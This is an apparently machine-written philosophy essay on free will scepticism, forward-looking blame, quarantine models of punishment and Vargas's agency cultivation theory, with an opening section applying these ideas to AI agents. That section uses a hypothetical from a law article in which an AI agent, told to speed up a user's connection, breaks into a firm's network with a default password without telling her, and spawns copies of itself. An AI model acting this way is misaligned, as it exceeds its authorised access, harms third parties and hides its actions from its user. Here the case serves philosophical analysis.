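# Holding AI agents responsible without basic desert: regulation, moral education and protection

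## What responsibility means when no one deserves blame

Philosophers mostly use "moral responsibility" to mean whatever makes an agent a fitting target of praise or blame for what it has done. Most people assume that a normal adult who knowingly does wrong has it, and that infants, animals and people with severe dementia do not. Free will sceptics deny that anyone is responsible in the sense of deserving blame simply for having acted badly. Many of them would still hold people to account, but only in ways that protect people, mend relationships or improve the wrongdoer. Philosophers developed this position for human beings, and it is an open question whether it also covers AI agents. These are AI systems that pursue goals by acting on their surroundings, and they are usually language models connected to software tools.

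In one version of a hypothetical case, a woman with a slow internet connection notices that a nearby firm's router still has its factory password, types it in and uses the firm's network for three months. In the other, she asks an AI agent to speed up her connection, and the agent finds the router, tries the factory password and uses the firm's network for three months without telling her. The second version simplifies an invented story that opens the law article *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026). In the original story, the firm is a defence contractor and two FBI agents come to the door.

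We might blame the woman because she deserves it, because she owes the firm an explanation and perhaps some money, or because a reprimand might make her think twice next time. Some of this still makes sense for the agent, since the firm will certainly want it stopped, but saying that the agent deserves blame sounds odd to most people. The sceptic thinks it should sound odd to say this about the woman too.

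### Basic desert and its neighbours

Derk Pereboom, a leading sceptic, gave a fairly exact definition in 2014 of the kind of responsibility that sceptics deny. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism About Moral Responsibility* (2018) quotes it in full. An agent is responsible for an action in this sense if it is hers in such a way that she would deserve blame if she understood that it was wrong, or praise if she understood that it was exemplary. The desert is *basic* because she would deserve this "just because she has performed the action, given an understanding of its moral status". It does not depend on any good that the blame might do or on any rules that people might agree to live by.

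Gregg Caruso and Stephen Morris isolate basic desert by imagining an all-knowing judge who hands out rewards and punishments after death, when nothing the judge does can deter, reform or protect anybody. If it still seems right that a trespasser should fare slightly worse than her honest neighbour, only basic desert could make it right.

In *Moral Responsibility Reconsidered*, Caruso and Pereboom distinguish several other senses of "responsible". One is causal, as when we say Hurricane Katrina was responsible for the destruction of New Orleans. Role responsibility, a term from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, covers the duties that come with a post. Caruso and Pereboom accept that machines can have it. An AI system that finds and detonates landmines is responsible for that job much as a bridge inspector is responsible for bridges. Civil liability is a legal duty to pay for damage. A sceptic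 can keep it, because a victim's right to compensation does not depend on anyone's deserving to suffer.

Philosophers distinguish three kinds of moral responsibility, called attributability, answerability and accountability. An action is *attributable* to someone when it reflects who they are. Einstein, who did not believe in free will, told an interviewer in 1929 that he claimed credit for nothing. We can still call him an original thinker without supposing that he deserved praise for it. Someone is *answerable* for an action when it is connected to their capacity to weigh reasons, so that others may sensibly ask "Why did you decide to do that?" and, if the answer is poor, ask for an apology or a change of ways. *Accountability* also permits sanctions. These include the reactive attitudes, which are emotional responses to how others treat us, such as resentment, indignation and gratitude.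 The philosopher P. F. Strawson made these attitudes central to the subject in 1962.

Caruso and Pereboom accept attributability and answerability. They reject accountability as philosophers usually describe it, in which wrongdoers basically deserve resentment and retribution. Pereboom's account of responsibility is forward-looking, so he justifies practices by their results. He justifies the demand for an answer by the future protection, reconciliation and moral formation it can achieve. Moral formation means improving an agent's dispositions by getting it to see and act on moral reasons.

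### Giving up desert or rebuilding it

The sceptics deny that anyone deserves blame because they think nobody is the ultimate source of their own character. The woman did not choose the temperament, upbringing and circumstances that made her someone who would type in the password. Her earlier choices shaped her too, but they had causes that run back to before she was born. Pure chance somewhere in that chain would not give her control either. Bruce Waller, another sceptic, says that deserving blame would require the "godlike power of making ourselves from scratch".

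Many philosophers are unpersuaded. *Can AI systems have free will?* (List, 2025) cites a recent survey in which almost 60% of professional philosophers called themselves compatibilists, meaning that they think free will can exist even if prior causes settle everything people do. Philosophers who do take the sceptical worry seriously can proceed in two quite different ways.

Pereboom's own view is hard incompatibilism, which holds that people lack the free will that basic desert requires, whether or not determinism is true (determinism is the thesis that earlier events and the laws of nature fix everything that happens). A hard incompatibilist therefore gives up basic desert and the practices that rest on it, and looks for replacements.

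Revisionism keeps responsibility but changes its basis. Its best-known defender, Manuel Vargas, agrees with the sceptics about much of the problem. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews article on his book *Building Better Beings*, he grants that ordinary thinking about freedom contains elements that conflict with determinism, and he finds it implausible that people have the undetermined freedom those elements require. Unlike Pereboom, he argues that it is more plausible to revise the idea of responsibility than to abolish it. His *Revisionism about free will* (2009) sets out how this view differs from both compatibilism and hard incompatibilism. On his agency cultivation model, praise and blame are worth having because they make people more responsive to moral considerations.

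This sort of view keeps a changed form of desert. As Caruso and Pereboom describe it, people within the practice may sincerely say that the trespasser deserves blame, while the good the practice does justifies it as a whole. Similarly, a footballer who handles the ball deserves to concede a free kick because a rule requires it, and that rule exists for the sake of the game.

Revisionists and hard incompatibilists might well treat the woman alike, but the difference between their views could matter more with a machine. A revisionist will ask, roughly, whether an AI agent is the kind of thing that could take part in the practice of praise and blame at all. A hard incompatibilist can consider each response separately and ask whether it would do any good.

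### On a level, up to a point

Sceptics about basic desert argue that no one deserves blame, because factors outside people's control made them what they are. An AI agent has the same excuse as humans, since a company trained it, somebody wrote its instructions, and it chose neither.

Pereboom's best-known argument shows how similar the cases of humans and AI agents are. He imagines a man called Plum, whom neuroscientists programmed at the start of his life so that his reasoning is often egoistic. As they intended, this leads Plum, in his present circumstances, to decide to kill a man called White. Plum has no irresistible urge to kill. He deliberates, and he is reasons-responsive, which means that he can recognise reasons and act on them. He can generally regulate what he does by moral reasons, but in this instance his egoism wins. Pereboom thinks that Plum does not deserve blame, and that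 the same would be true if ordinary natural causes had shaped him instead of neuroscientists. Compatibilists dispute one or the other of these claims, but anyone who accepts both can hardly treat training as a special excuse for a machine. On this view, training does not by itself distinguish an AI agent that trespasses from a human who does, and neither deserves blame.

Practices that suit the woman may not suit the agent, even if neither deserves blame. A hurricane doesn't deserve blame either, but reasoning with it would be pointless. Each forward-looking practice has its own conditions. Protection requires the least of its target. The firm can change its router password, which keeps out the woman and the agent equally well. Demanding an explanation is worthwhile only if the target acts for reasons and can report them. Moral formation requires a target that can come to see why the network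 was not its to use, and then behave differently because of it. Reconciliation requires a relationship to repair. An agent may therefore be a good candidate for some of these practices and a hopeless one for others.

The minimum requirement for holding something responsible should be that it is an agent. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List gives three conditions for minimal intentional agency, none of which mentions consciousness. The entity must have states that represent how things are, which function as beliefs, and states that represent how it would like things to be, which function as desires or goals. It must also be able to act on its surroundings to pursue those goals in light of those beliefs. A person who believes there is tea in the kitchen, wants tea and goes to the kitchen meets all three conditions, and List thinks many animals, companies and robots do too.

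To judge whether a language model meets these conditions, List asks whether we can explain its behaviour well without describing it as an agent. If we can't, that counts as evidence of agency. *Can AI systems have free will?* (List, 2024), an earlier draft of the free will paper, used this test to exclude thermostats and simple chess computers, which we can describe just as well as mechanisms. The standard doubt about language models is that they give different answers to different users and may only be producing text that fits the prompt. List replies, following Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann, that an accurate internal picture of the world could be very useful for predicting text, so training might produce belief-like states as a by-product. He leaves this as a largely empirical question. That seems right in general, though in the router case it is hard to say what the agent did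 without saying that it was trying to get a faster connection and took the factory password to be a way to get one.

List goes further and argues that a system has free will if it has intentional agency, alternatives to choose from and control over its actions. He says that sceptics such as Pereboom reject this view. They may disagree less than this suggests, because Plum seems to have all three capacities in List's sense, and Pereboom objects only that these are not enough for desert. A hard incompatibilist could therefore accept most of what List says about machines without changing their view of who deserves what.

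List thinks moral responsibility requires more than such free will. He holds that an entity must also be able to make judgements about right and wrong and respond to them, and must have the information it needs to do so. He calls such agents "conversable", a word he takes from Philip Pettit, meaning that others can challenge their actions with moral reasons and they can offer reasons back. Dogs are not conversable, but List thinks a company with a working ethics committee may be. He saw no barrier in principle to conversable machines, but did not claim that any such machines existed when he wrote. Conversability is close to what answerability and moral formation require, so it matters to the sceptic as much as to anyone.

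### The responsibility gap

If the agent that entered the network is not a fit target for blame, there may be no person who is either, as Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004). Ordinarily the operator is responsible for a machine that works as specified, and the manufacturer is responsible for one that does not. Machines that learn disrupt this arrangement because they change their own rules while in use. In one of Matthias's examples, a lift teaches itself the traffic patterns of an office tower and one day leaves an executive stuck on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, and nobody else had control of the lift's behaviour either. Matthias concluded that no one can justly be held responsible, since responsibility requires control. A responsibility gap is a harm like this one, caused by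 an autonomous system, for which no person seems to be to blame.

The older problem of many hands can look similar, but there people are at fault, whereas in Matthias's cases everyone may have done their job properly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) illustrates the problem with the Therac-25, a radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s. Bad software, poor testing and a feeble response to accident reports all contributed, and it was hard to blame any single person.

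List doubts that unpredictability alone excuses manufacturers and operators, so such gaps may arise less easily than Matthias suggests. Matthias himself concedes that a lift maker might be responsible for selling an unpredictable lift without a proper warning. List adds that a gap does not justify blaming the machine, just as a storm does not become responsible because no one else is.

Scepticism about basic desert changes what a responsibility gap is. On a definition that List adapts from Johannes Himmelreich, there is a gap when a merely minimal agent does something, nobody else is fully responsible for it, and a normal human who had done the same thing would have been responsible. If being responsible means deserving blame in the basic sense, the last condition is never met, because the human would not have deserved blame either. The remaining problem is more practical. The firm wants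 somebody to explain the intrusion, pay for it and make sure it does not happen again, and there may be no one in a position to do all of that. Different parties could still do parts of it, even though none of them would deserve any blame.

### Which thing to hold responsible

It is clear whom to address in the woman's case but not in the AI agent's, where the word "it" can refer to several things. The *model* is the trained network. An *instance* is one running copy of the model, and a company may run many at once. The *deployed agent*, which does the work, consists of one or more instances, possibly of different models, together with the instructions, memory and tools that someone has given them.

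In the full version of Arbel and colleagues' story, the agent starts seventeen copies of itself, brings in cheap instances of another company's model, and consults an outside service that uses its own AI systems. By the time anyone investigates, the cheap instances no longer exist, and no one will claim the copy that approved the connection. Arbel and colleagues ask whether the original and its copies are one agent or eighteen. List holds that agency belongs to the whole system, not to the computer it runs on. This rules out blaming the chips but leaves open where one system stops and the next begins.

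Someone who believes in basic desert has to work out who the culprit is. The sceptic also has to work out what would help, since each forward-looking measure acts on a particular thing. Removing the deployed agent's access to the network protects the firm but doesn't change the model. Explaining to one instance why it should have asked first may change what it does for the rest of its run, but that change can be lost when the run ends. Retraining the model affects every future copy, including those that will work for people with no connection to the firm.

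## What free will sceptics put in place of desert

Derk Pereboom and Gregg Caruso have written about how to treat wrongdoers if nobody deserves blame in the basic sense. For everyday wrongs, they keep a kind of blame that doesn't presuppose desert. For dangerous crime, they would replace punishment with something closer to quarantine.

Suppose Martin drives home drunk from a party and knocks his neighbour Ruth off her bicycle, breaking her wrist. He has driven drunk before, and he knew he shouldn't. The sceptics think he doesn't deserve to suffer for it. But Ruth is still injured, and Martin could drive drunk again because he still has a car.

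### Blame as protest

Pereboom set out a forward-looking account of responsibility in 2014 and developed it in *Wrongdoing and the Moral Emotions* (2021). On this account, holding Martin responsible starts when Ruth knocks on his door the next day and asks why he drove. Caruso (2023) writes in *Preemptive Incapacitation, Victim's Rights, Desert, and Respect for Persons* that the aim of asking is to get a wrongdoer to acknowledge a disposition to act badly. Ruth is also asking to learn the answer, since Martin might have an excuse. If somebody had spiked his lemonade, he would have no such disposition to acknowledge, and Ruth should question that person instead.

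Martin has no excuse. He says it was late, taxis are expensive and he felt fine. Ruth tells him that what he did was wrong and asks him never to do it again. Dana Nelkin describes much the same sequence in *Free Will Skepticism and Obligation Skepticism*. The person blaming asks for the wrongdoer's reasoning, says that the act was wrong, and asks him to work at getting rid of the disposition behind it. If this succeeds, Martin stops because he has come to see how little a taxi fare matters next to someone's life. He might instead stop only because he is afraid of Ruth's brother, which would make the roads safer but wouldn't be moral formation.

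The exchange aims at protection, reconciliation and moral formation, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a separate basis for each. People harmed or threatened by a wrongdoer have a right to protect themselves. They may also want to repair the relationship, and they have an interest in the wrongdoer becoming a better person. Pereboom (2021), in *Crime, Protection, and Compassion*, adds the victim's integrity. Someone may stand up to a bully partly to protect the next target and partly to keep their own sense of integrity. This gives Ruth a reason to protest even if she expects Martin to shrug and never wants to speak to him again.

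Some philosophers will say that this isn't blame, because to blame someone is to think that he deserves it. Pereboom replies that blame can be a form of moral protest, an idea he takes from Pamela Hieronymi and others, and that protest requires neither desert nor resentment. The disagreement is partly about the word "blame", since Ruth has the same reasons for knocking on Martin's door whether or not we call what she does there blame.

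None of this would have worked on the night of the accident, when Martin was too drunk to follow an argument. Caruso says a wrongdoer is a suitable target for protest because he is responsive to reasons and because we care about his moral formation and reconciling with him.

Ruth would presumably also like Martin to make a promise and keep it. Elzein (2025), in *Crime, Public Health, and Inhumane Objectivity*, calls this taken responsibility, which means committing oneself sincerely and conscientiously to some future aim. Drawing on Doret de Ruyter, she says it takes enough rationality to interpret other people's needs, some concern for those needs, and the willpower to act on that concern when it is inconvenient. A child whose parents put her in charge of the hamster can have all of these to some degree. Her parents may scold her for forgetting to feed it without thinking she deserves to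 suffer.

### What takes the place of anger

Ruth will probably be angry. Pereboom thinks that moral anger usually presupposes basic desert and so would tend to fade in people who stopped believing in desert. He also cites studies suggesting that angry responses tend to make things worse. He recommends replacing anger with a stance of moral protest, which is a settled opposition to someone because of what they have done or are disposed to do. This stance can be confrontational, and his models for it are Gandhi and Martin Luther King Jr.

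Sceptics have also suggested gentler feelings to go with the protest. Pereboom has proposed sadness, and many others favour disappointment. Ruth can feel either without wanting Martin to suffer. Martin can feel regret, which *The Stance of Moral Protest*, a chapter of Pereboom's 2021 book, distinguishes from guilt. Both are painful, but regret doesn't involve the thought that one basically deserves the pain.

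Pereboom accepts that risky self-defence needs a stronger emotion than sadness, and he proposes a "measured aggressive stance", in which the defender treats the attacker as wrongly posing a threat but not as deserving harm. Once the danger has passed, he wants compassion to accompany protest. On the account he adapts from Martha Nussbaum, compassion is a response to serious, undeserved misfortune, and he counts being a wrongdoer as a misfortune in itself. He cites informal surveys by Victor Tadros, in which most respondents thought it worse for their child to be a serious wrongdoer, rightly convicted, than to be innocent and wrongly convicted. Informal surveys can't prove much, but many parents would probably recognise the feeling.

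Caruso, in *How to Live Well without Free Will* (2026), takes a similar view. He describes moral anger as a burden that people would shed by giving up belief in free will, and he recommends empathy, humility and loving-kindness. He denies that this means being passive, since people should still respond actively to harm.

Hieronymi disagrees about anger in her review of *Wrongdoing and the Moral Emotions* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. She imagines an entrenched chauvinist who complains of having to "lower our standards" to promote women. She resents what he does, though she doesn't believe he could think otherwise. Her anger registers his disrespect and isn't a means to anything. Similarly, we can distrust an unreliable person without supposing that he could make himself reliable.

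Her example is hard to dismiss. If some anger doesn't depend on any assumption about what its target could have done, scepticism gives no reason to abandon it. Pereboom is left with the practical claim that anger does harm. Hieronymi answers that perhaps the people it is aimed at should learn to be less fragile. That seems fair as a long-term ambition, but in the meantime Martin may well listen better if Ruth isn't shouting.

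### Confinement without punishment

Martin apologises and means it, but three weeks later Ruth's brother sees him driving drunk again. Protest has failed, at least for now, so the next question is what anyone may do to stop him.

The public health-quarantine model, which Caruso built on earlier work by Pereboom, answers by comparing dangerous offenders with carriers of disease. Caruso (2023), in *Rejecting Retributivism*, states the core argument roughly as follows:

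1. Criminals are not responsible for their crimes in the basic desert sense.
2. Many carriers of dangerous diseases are not responsible in any sense for having caught them.
3. It is nevertheless sometimes permissible to quarantine carriers, because people have a right to protect themselves and to prevent harm to others.
4. For similar reasons, it could be as legitimate to detain a dangerous criminal as to quarantine a carrier.

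Caruso and Pereboom base the argument on the right to defend oneself and others, although they could have based it on the overall good that confinement does. The choice matters because the right of self-defence has limits. In Daniel Farrell's version, which Pereboom adopts as a starting point, a person may inflict the minimum harm needed to stop an unjust aggressor. She may also threaten that harm in advance and carry out the threat if the aggressor attacks anyway. The state holds these rights on behalf of the people it protects.

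Caruso derives from this a principle of least infringement, which requires the state to use the least restrictive measure that will protect the public. We don't quarantine people for the common cold, and for some minor crimes he thinks monitoring may be the most the state can justify. In Martin's case, the state should first try something like a device that keeps his car from starting until he passes a breath test. If he borrows his sister's car instead, the state could try a curfew or daily checks. It may confine him only if he remains a serious threat and nothing milder works.

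Fairness also requires the state to try to rehabilitate the people it confines, just as it requires doctors to try to cure the patients they quarantine. Martin should therefore get treatment for his drinking. Even if treatment never works and the state has to hold him indefinitely to protect the public, it should not make his life more miserable than that protection requires. Under what Caruso calls the principle of normality, life in confinement should resemble life outside as far as possible, and the inmate should lose no right except liberty.

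These measures are for cases where prevention has failed. Caruso thinks a justice system that waits for crimes and then reacts is a bad one, like a health service that relies on quarantine and neglects clean water. He wants the state to tackle poverty, homelessness, abuse, untreated mental illness and poor schooling, which he sees as causes of both ill health and crime. The aim is for everyone to have enough of six things: health, reasoning, self-determination, attachment, personal security and respect. For Martin, prevention might have meant a night bus, or a place at an alcohol clinic two years earlier.

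The model is also meant to appeal to people who haven't given up on free will. Caruso argues that anyone who intentionally harms another person needs a justification that meets a high standard of proof. Every account of basic desert faces serious unanswered objections, so he thinks none is secure enough to justify putting someone in prison. Raff Donelson objects that uncertainty also makes it risky not to punish, because if the state has a duty to punish the guilty, it does wrong by letting them off. Caruso replies that most retributivists (people who think wrongdoers deserve punishment) now hold that desert permits punishment but doesn't require it. This seems a good answer to them, but it won't persuade a strict follower of Kant, who thinks the state must punish the guilty.

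### Dangerous people who have done nothing

In *Comments on Gregg Caruso's Rejecting Retributivism*, Kelly McCormick (2023) finds a gap in the model. If nobody deserves harm, then everyone is innocent in that sense, including murderers. McCormick asks what would stop a state that may still confine people who have committed violent crimes from also confining people who probably will.

The worry has some basis in fact, because researchers do look for early signs of violence. Pereboom cites a well-known study in which Avshalom Caspi and colleagues analysed data on 442 New Zealand men. Those who had been maltreated as children and also carried a low-activity variant of a particular gene made up 12% of the men in their birth cohort but accounted for 44% of its violent convictions. Among the severely abused men with that variant, 85% developed some form of antisocial behaviour. That percentage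 describes a small group, since the study included only 33 severely abused men with or without the variant, and antisocial behaviour includes acts much less serious than murder. Still, a government that cared only about safety might be tempted to act on such figures.

Caruso begins his reply by separating two meanings of "innocent". Sceptics can't use the meaning that depends on desert, but they can call someone innocent if he didn't cause the crime by intentional action. Self-defence also gives nobody a right to harm people who pose no threat. Together, these points explain why the state mustn't confine Sally for a shooting that Fred carried out. They don't settle whether it may confine someone who has done nothing yet but may be dangerous, such as a cousin of Martin's who drinks as much as Martin does and has just bought his first car.

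In the cousin's case, Caruso also argues that liberty matters in itself and that governments would probably misuse a power to detain people who haven't offended. Screening for violent tendencies can be invasive, and current methods produce many false positives. Caruso compares the causes of crime to the dials of a huge combination lock, which stays shut if even one dial is out of place. Following Jean Floud and Warren Young, he gives everyone who has not committed a crime a presumption of harmlessness, much like the presumption of innocence. He adds that the clearest warning signs are often crimes already. For example, a would-be school shooter who posts a video of his plans gives the police grounds to act before he attacks anyone.

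Caruso allows exceptions in extreme cases. He and Pereboom imagine a man who has unknowingly taken a drug that makes it virtually certain he will murder someone within the week. There is no antidote, and he is too strong for monitoring to be enough. Almost everyone would lock him up until the drug wears off. Caruso says this is justified because the drug has destroyed the man's ability to respond to reasons, not simply because he is almost certain to commit murder. If someone can still respond to reasons, we should argue with him and warn him, and in nearly every real case leave him free until he commits a crime.

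Most of these replies would weaken if prediction improved. The reply about reasons would not, but it is hard to derive from self-defence alone, since a sober man planning a murder may be as dangerous as the drugged man. Caruso also has to appeal to respect for persons, and he does. His model therefore depends on more than the analogy with disease, as he acknowledges when he says prevention doesn't override every other consideration.

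McCormick raises the related problem that a psychopath has no real choice about accepting treatment from the state if the only alternative is a lifetime in confinement. Caruso answers that a diagnosis alone would never justify confining anyone, and that people would keep the right to refuse treatment. But he also says that the state may impose restrictions when safety requires them. A repeat offender like Martin could therefore have to choose between treatment and remaining confined. He would be under pressure to accept treatment, even if the state weren't using the threat of confinement as a punishment.

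### Compensating the people we confine

In *Hard Determinism and Punishment* (2011), Saul Smilansky argues that hard determinists, who deny free will because they think determinism is true, must replace punishment with "funishment", which is incarceration pleasant enough to make up for lost freedom. His argument applies to other free will sceptics too. A Marginal Revolution blog post with the same title (2011) gives the steps. It is wrong to punish people for what is not their fault or under their control. Incarceration is a punishment, so justice requires the state to compensate the people it incarcerates. But prisons that pleasant would probably cause a large increase in crime, which would also be unjust. Smilansky calls this a practical reductio, meaning that the view becomes impossible to accept when put into practice.

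Caruso denies that confinement on the quarantine model is punishment, but this doesn't help sceptics much, because Martin loses his freedom whatever the state calls it. They do better to dispute how much the state owes him. If it quarantines a traveller with a dangerous infection, it should provide decent food and medical care, and perhaps replace her lost wages, but few people would say it owes her the comforts of a holiday resort. The analogy with disease is weak here, though, because comfort might make prison a weaker deterrent to crime but wouldn't tempt many people to catch an infection.

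Pereboom accepts that a workable system probably needs some general deterrence, which means discouraging people other than the offender. This is harder to justify than restraining Martin for what he might do. If the state holds him longer to frighten other drivers, it seems to use him for their benefit. This is the standard objection to Jeremy Bentham's view that punishment should maximise overall happiness. Nelkin suggests that desert could meet the objection, because a criminal who deserves harm has less reason to complain when others benefit from it. A sceptic can't give this answer, so Pereboom allows general deterrence only within the limits of Kant's rule against treating people merely as means.

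Deterrence may be justified less often than he would like. Elzein points out in *Deterrence and Self-Defence* that harming someone in self-defence is justified only when no relatively harmless alternative exists. There are few harmless ways to stop a dangerous individual, but many ways to prevent crime in general. A town that has never tried running a night bus, for example, can hardly claim that it needs to punish Martin to deter others.

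Smilansky's objection thus depends partly on the factual question of how much crime a humane system would fail to deter. Such a system could still deter some crime, since most people would hate to lose their freedom even to a comfortable prison. But if the loss of deterrence were large, sceptics would have to choose between protecting victims and treating offenders as well as they say justice demands.

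### Persons and patients

Critics also often complain that sceptics would treat wrongdoers as cases to manage. P. F. Strawson called this way of seeing people the objective attitude, and the history of medical approaches to crime gives critics some reason to fear it. Elzein tries to answer the complaint, although she is more optimistic than Caruso and Pereboom that people sometimes have basic desert.

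She argues that treatment dehumanises people when it needlessly damages their ability to take responsibility or denies them the chance to. Medicine has often done this, to ordinary patients as well as criminals, and she thinks the remedy is to make medicine more ethical. Giving up desert does not require such treatment. If the state sedated Martin until he lost interest in driving, it would be treating him as a faulty machine. It could instead ask him to agree to the breath-test device, attend a clinic and do something for Ruth while her wrist heals. That would leave him a good deal to take responsibility for, and nobody would have to think he deserved to suffer.

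Elzein's answer works best for people who already have the abilities she describes. Some offenders lack them because of serious mental illness. For these offenders, Caruso recommends treatment that aims to restore rationality and self-government where possible. This aim is reasonable, but until treatment succeeds there may be little alternative to managing these offenders.

### What victims are owed

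McCormick also thinks that kindness to offenders can harm their victims. In her example, a man called Brock drugs and sexually assaults a student, Aaliyah, at a party, and a court convicts him. If the trial has frightened him so much that he is no longer dangerous, he may not be confined at all under the model. Or he might spend a year in a pleasant prison with skiing and tennis, then return to the small college where he and Aaliyah study the same subject. She might have to change her course or leave.

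Caruso replies that Brock would probably still be a threat, so the state could confine him, and keep confining him after a year if necessary. It could also ban him from the college to protect Aaliyah. Caruso adds that retributivism would not necessarily serve her better, because it punishes offenders as they deserve, not as victims want. And if sceptics are right, refusing a victim revenge does not violate her rights.

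The ban seems to solve the problem of the shared college. Caruso's evidence that Brock is dangerous is weaker. He cites a study of 53 campuses in which serial perpetrators committed more than 87% of the sexual assaults that involved alcohol. That could be true even if most perpetrators offended only once, since a few men may commit many assaults each. The reply also doesn't deal with a Brock who is no danger to anyone. The model can require him to answer for what he did, compensate Aaliyah and stay away from her, but it doesn't allow him to be imprisoned. Sceptics have to accept this, just as they would have to accept that Martin couldn't be locked up if he gave up drinking for good, even if Ruth still wanted him to be.

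### What each practice requires of its target

- Asking for an explanation requires someone who can give their reasons.
- Protest, if the aim is to change someone, requires a target who can understand a moral objection. A victim may still have reason to protest to someone who ignores her.
- Moral formation requires someone whom moral reasons can change.
- Reconciliation requires people on both sides who want to repair the relationship.
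- Taking responsibility requires some grasp of other people's needs, concern for them, and enough willpower to keep a commitment.
- Deterrence requires someone who understands a threat, wants to avoid what it threatens, and can control their behaviour accordingly.
- Restraint requires a serious threat that nothing milder would remove. If the person is reasons-responsive, Caruso would in practice also require that they have already committed an offence.
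- Care during confinement requires someone whose life can go better or worse.
- Prevention through better social conditions requires nothing of any particular person. A night bus works whether or not Martin has learned anything.

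## Blame as a way of making better moral agents

Graham runs a small accounts office, and every Friday he gets a laugh by reading out his trainee's spelling mistakes. Two colleagues tell him that he is humiliating her and stop having lunch with him. He stops the readings. When a friend asks why, he says that people in the office are touchy about spelling. At the Christmas party he does an impression of the cleaner's stammer.

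The blame changed what Graham does on Fridays but did little to improve his understanding. Pereboom sees forward-looking blame as a protest that makes no claim about desert, and he would say that the blame hasn't yet produced moral formation in Graham. Other philosophers also justify blame by its results, but they disagree about which results count.

### Blame as influence

Defenders of the moral influence theory, such as Moritz Schlick and J. J. C. Smart in the twentieth century, think praise and blame are worthwhile because they make people more disposed to behave well. On this theory, a person is responsible for an act if praising or blaming him for it would tend to have that effect. Graham was responsible for mocking Tess because a telling-off could stop him from doing it again. If he had insulted her in his sleep, he would not have been responsible, because a telling-off would not change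 what he says in his sleep. Part of the theory's appeal is that Graham can be responsible even if earlier causes settled what he did, as long as blame can influence what he does next.

On this theory, the colleagues only partly succeeded, given the Christmas party. Graham's failure to understand is a problem only because it makes him more likely to behave badly again.

The theory counts too many agents as responsible. C. A. Campbell pointed out in 1951 that punishing a dog for stealing chops may well improve its behaviour, but few people would conclude that the dog is morally responsible. A stern voice may also work on a toddler who draws on the wallpaper. We would normally only pretend to be stern with the toddler, but we would mean it with an adult guest who did the same thing out of spite. Under the theory, we have no reason to treat them differently if sternness works equally well on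 both.

The theory that blame is justified by its influence also seems to permit blaming the innocent. A man might reform sooner if his neighbours resented his children as well as him. Defenders of the theory can add a rule of fairness that forbids this, but then that rule, rather than influence, explains why it matters whether someone is guilty.

Another complaint is that the theory has us treat people as things to manage. Herbert Morris imagined a pill that instantly gives whoever takes it an aversion to violence. If all we want is better conduct, it is hard to say why we should argue with a violent man rather than give him the pill. The theory also seems to misdescribe what people do when they blame. In 1987 a French court convicted Klaus Barbie, a Nazi war criminal who had tortured children more than forty years earlier. The people who were indignant at him were not trying to improve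 him.

### What Vargas changes

Vargas's agency cultivation model, from *Building Better Beings* (2013), still justifies blame by its effects, but the effect that matters is responsiveness to moral considerations. A moral consideration is anything that ought to play a part in someone's thinking about what to do, such as Tess's humiliation. Being responsive to it means noticing it and governing oneself accordingly. Vargas prefers "considerations" to "reasons" because people often respond to a nagging feeling, or imagine themselves in another person's place, without being able to state a reason.

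Vargas expects this to begin with cruder motives. Graham, for example, stopped because he wanted company at lunch. Vargas thinks that under many conditions people internalise norms they first obeyed for such motives. He draws on Chandra Sripada and Stephen Stich, who describe people with internalised norms as ready to comply even when they have nothing to gain and nobody is likely to catch them. Graham would have internalised his colleagues' norm if he kept quiet about Tess's spelling even among friends who would have enjoyed the joke.

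Vargas also justifies the practice of blame as a whole, rather than each act of blame. The practice is justified by making people more responsive to moral considerations over time, and those who take part in it follow its norms without having to calculate the effects of each rebuke. Graham's colleagues can therefore be sincerely angry about what he has done without aiming to improve him. Vargas thinks this is fortunate, because people who felt nothing would soon stop holding one another to account. He even suggests that a norm of blaming people according to what they deserve could make us better. So he can allow indignation at Barbie, so long as attitudes like it generally help people to live by moral considerations. He also has a reason against blaming innocent relatives, since a practice that blamed people at random would teach them very little about what they ought to do.

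Vargas limits blame to people with certain capacities. Besides ordinary abilities, such as forming beliefs and carrying out plans, they must be able to detect the relevant moral consideration and act on it. When someone fails to do so, as Graham did, Vargas asks whether they would notice the consideration and act on it in a suitable proportion of similar situations. If they would, they had the capacity and didn't use it.

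These capacities vary with a person's circumstances and with the kind of consideration at stake. Graham is tactful with clients, which suggests that he could have noticed Tess's embarrassment in an ordinary meeting, though perhaps not after two nights without sleep.

The test depends on how similar the situations have to be and what proportion is suitable. Vargas would set both at whatever level best cultivates moral responsiveness. If only identical situations counted as similar, and determinism were true, Graham would mock Tess every time, and no wrongdoer would ever be open to blame. A very loose standard would expose even scrupulous people to blame much of the time. Vargas wants a "Goldilocks notion of capacity" that avoids both extremes.

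### Old theory, new name?

Harland argues in *Beyond the Moral Influence Theory* that the model is the older theory under another name, because Vargas requires so little for responsiveness. He counts feelings that people can't explain and considerations that they detect unconsciously. One of his examples is perceiving that a quiet friend needs consoling, which many dogs can do. Toddlers respond to other people's distress by hugging them or fetching an adult, and rats will free a caged companion and share food with it. If all of this is responsiveness to moral considerations, Vargas's model, like the older theory, includes creatures he wanted to exclude.

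Harland also imagines a boy who grows up in a society that detests racism. When he is cruel to children of other races, his parents confiscate his tablet and his teacher sends him to the naughty corner. After some years he recoils from his own prejudice even when he has no punishment to fear. But if someone asks him why people of other races should be treated equally, he can say only that they just should. Another boy, in a religiously conservative society, comes to believe through a similar process that homosexuality is wrong. In Harland's view, neither boy has become a moral agent, because each has only absorbed what the people around him enforced. Vargas could require more of moral agents, perhaps that they examine their convictions critically, but it would then be much harder to believe that praise and blame produce such agents.

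Vargas's best reply is probably an intermediate standard. A person who responds to a consideration can recognise it in an unfamiliar form and tell when it is absent. A dog that has learned not to steal chops has learned about its owner's temper, and would see nothing wrong with stealing a purse. The boy who rejects racism may be doing better. If he objects when his friends leave out a girl because of her accent, he has learned more than a list of forbidden remarks, even if, like plenty of decent adults, he can't explain himself. Graham hasn't become responsive by this standard, because he learned to leave spelling alone but saw nothing wrong with mocking a stammer.

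To give this reply, Vargas would have to accept that toddlers are slightly responsible for some things, such as ignoring a crying friend, although he claimed that his model puts the line "in exactly the right place". He would also need evidence that blame produces this more flexible kind of response and not just obedience.

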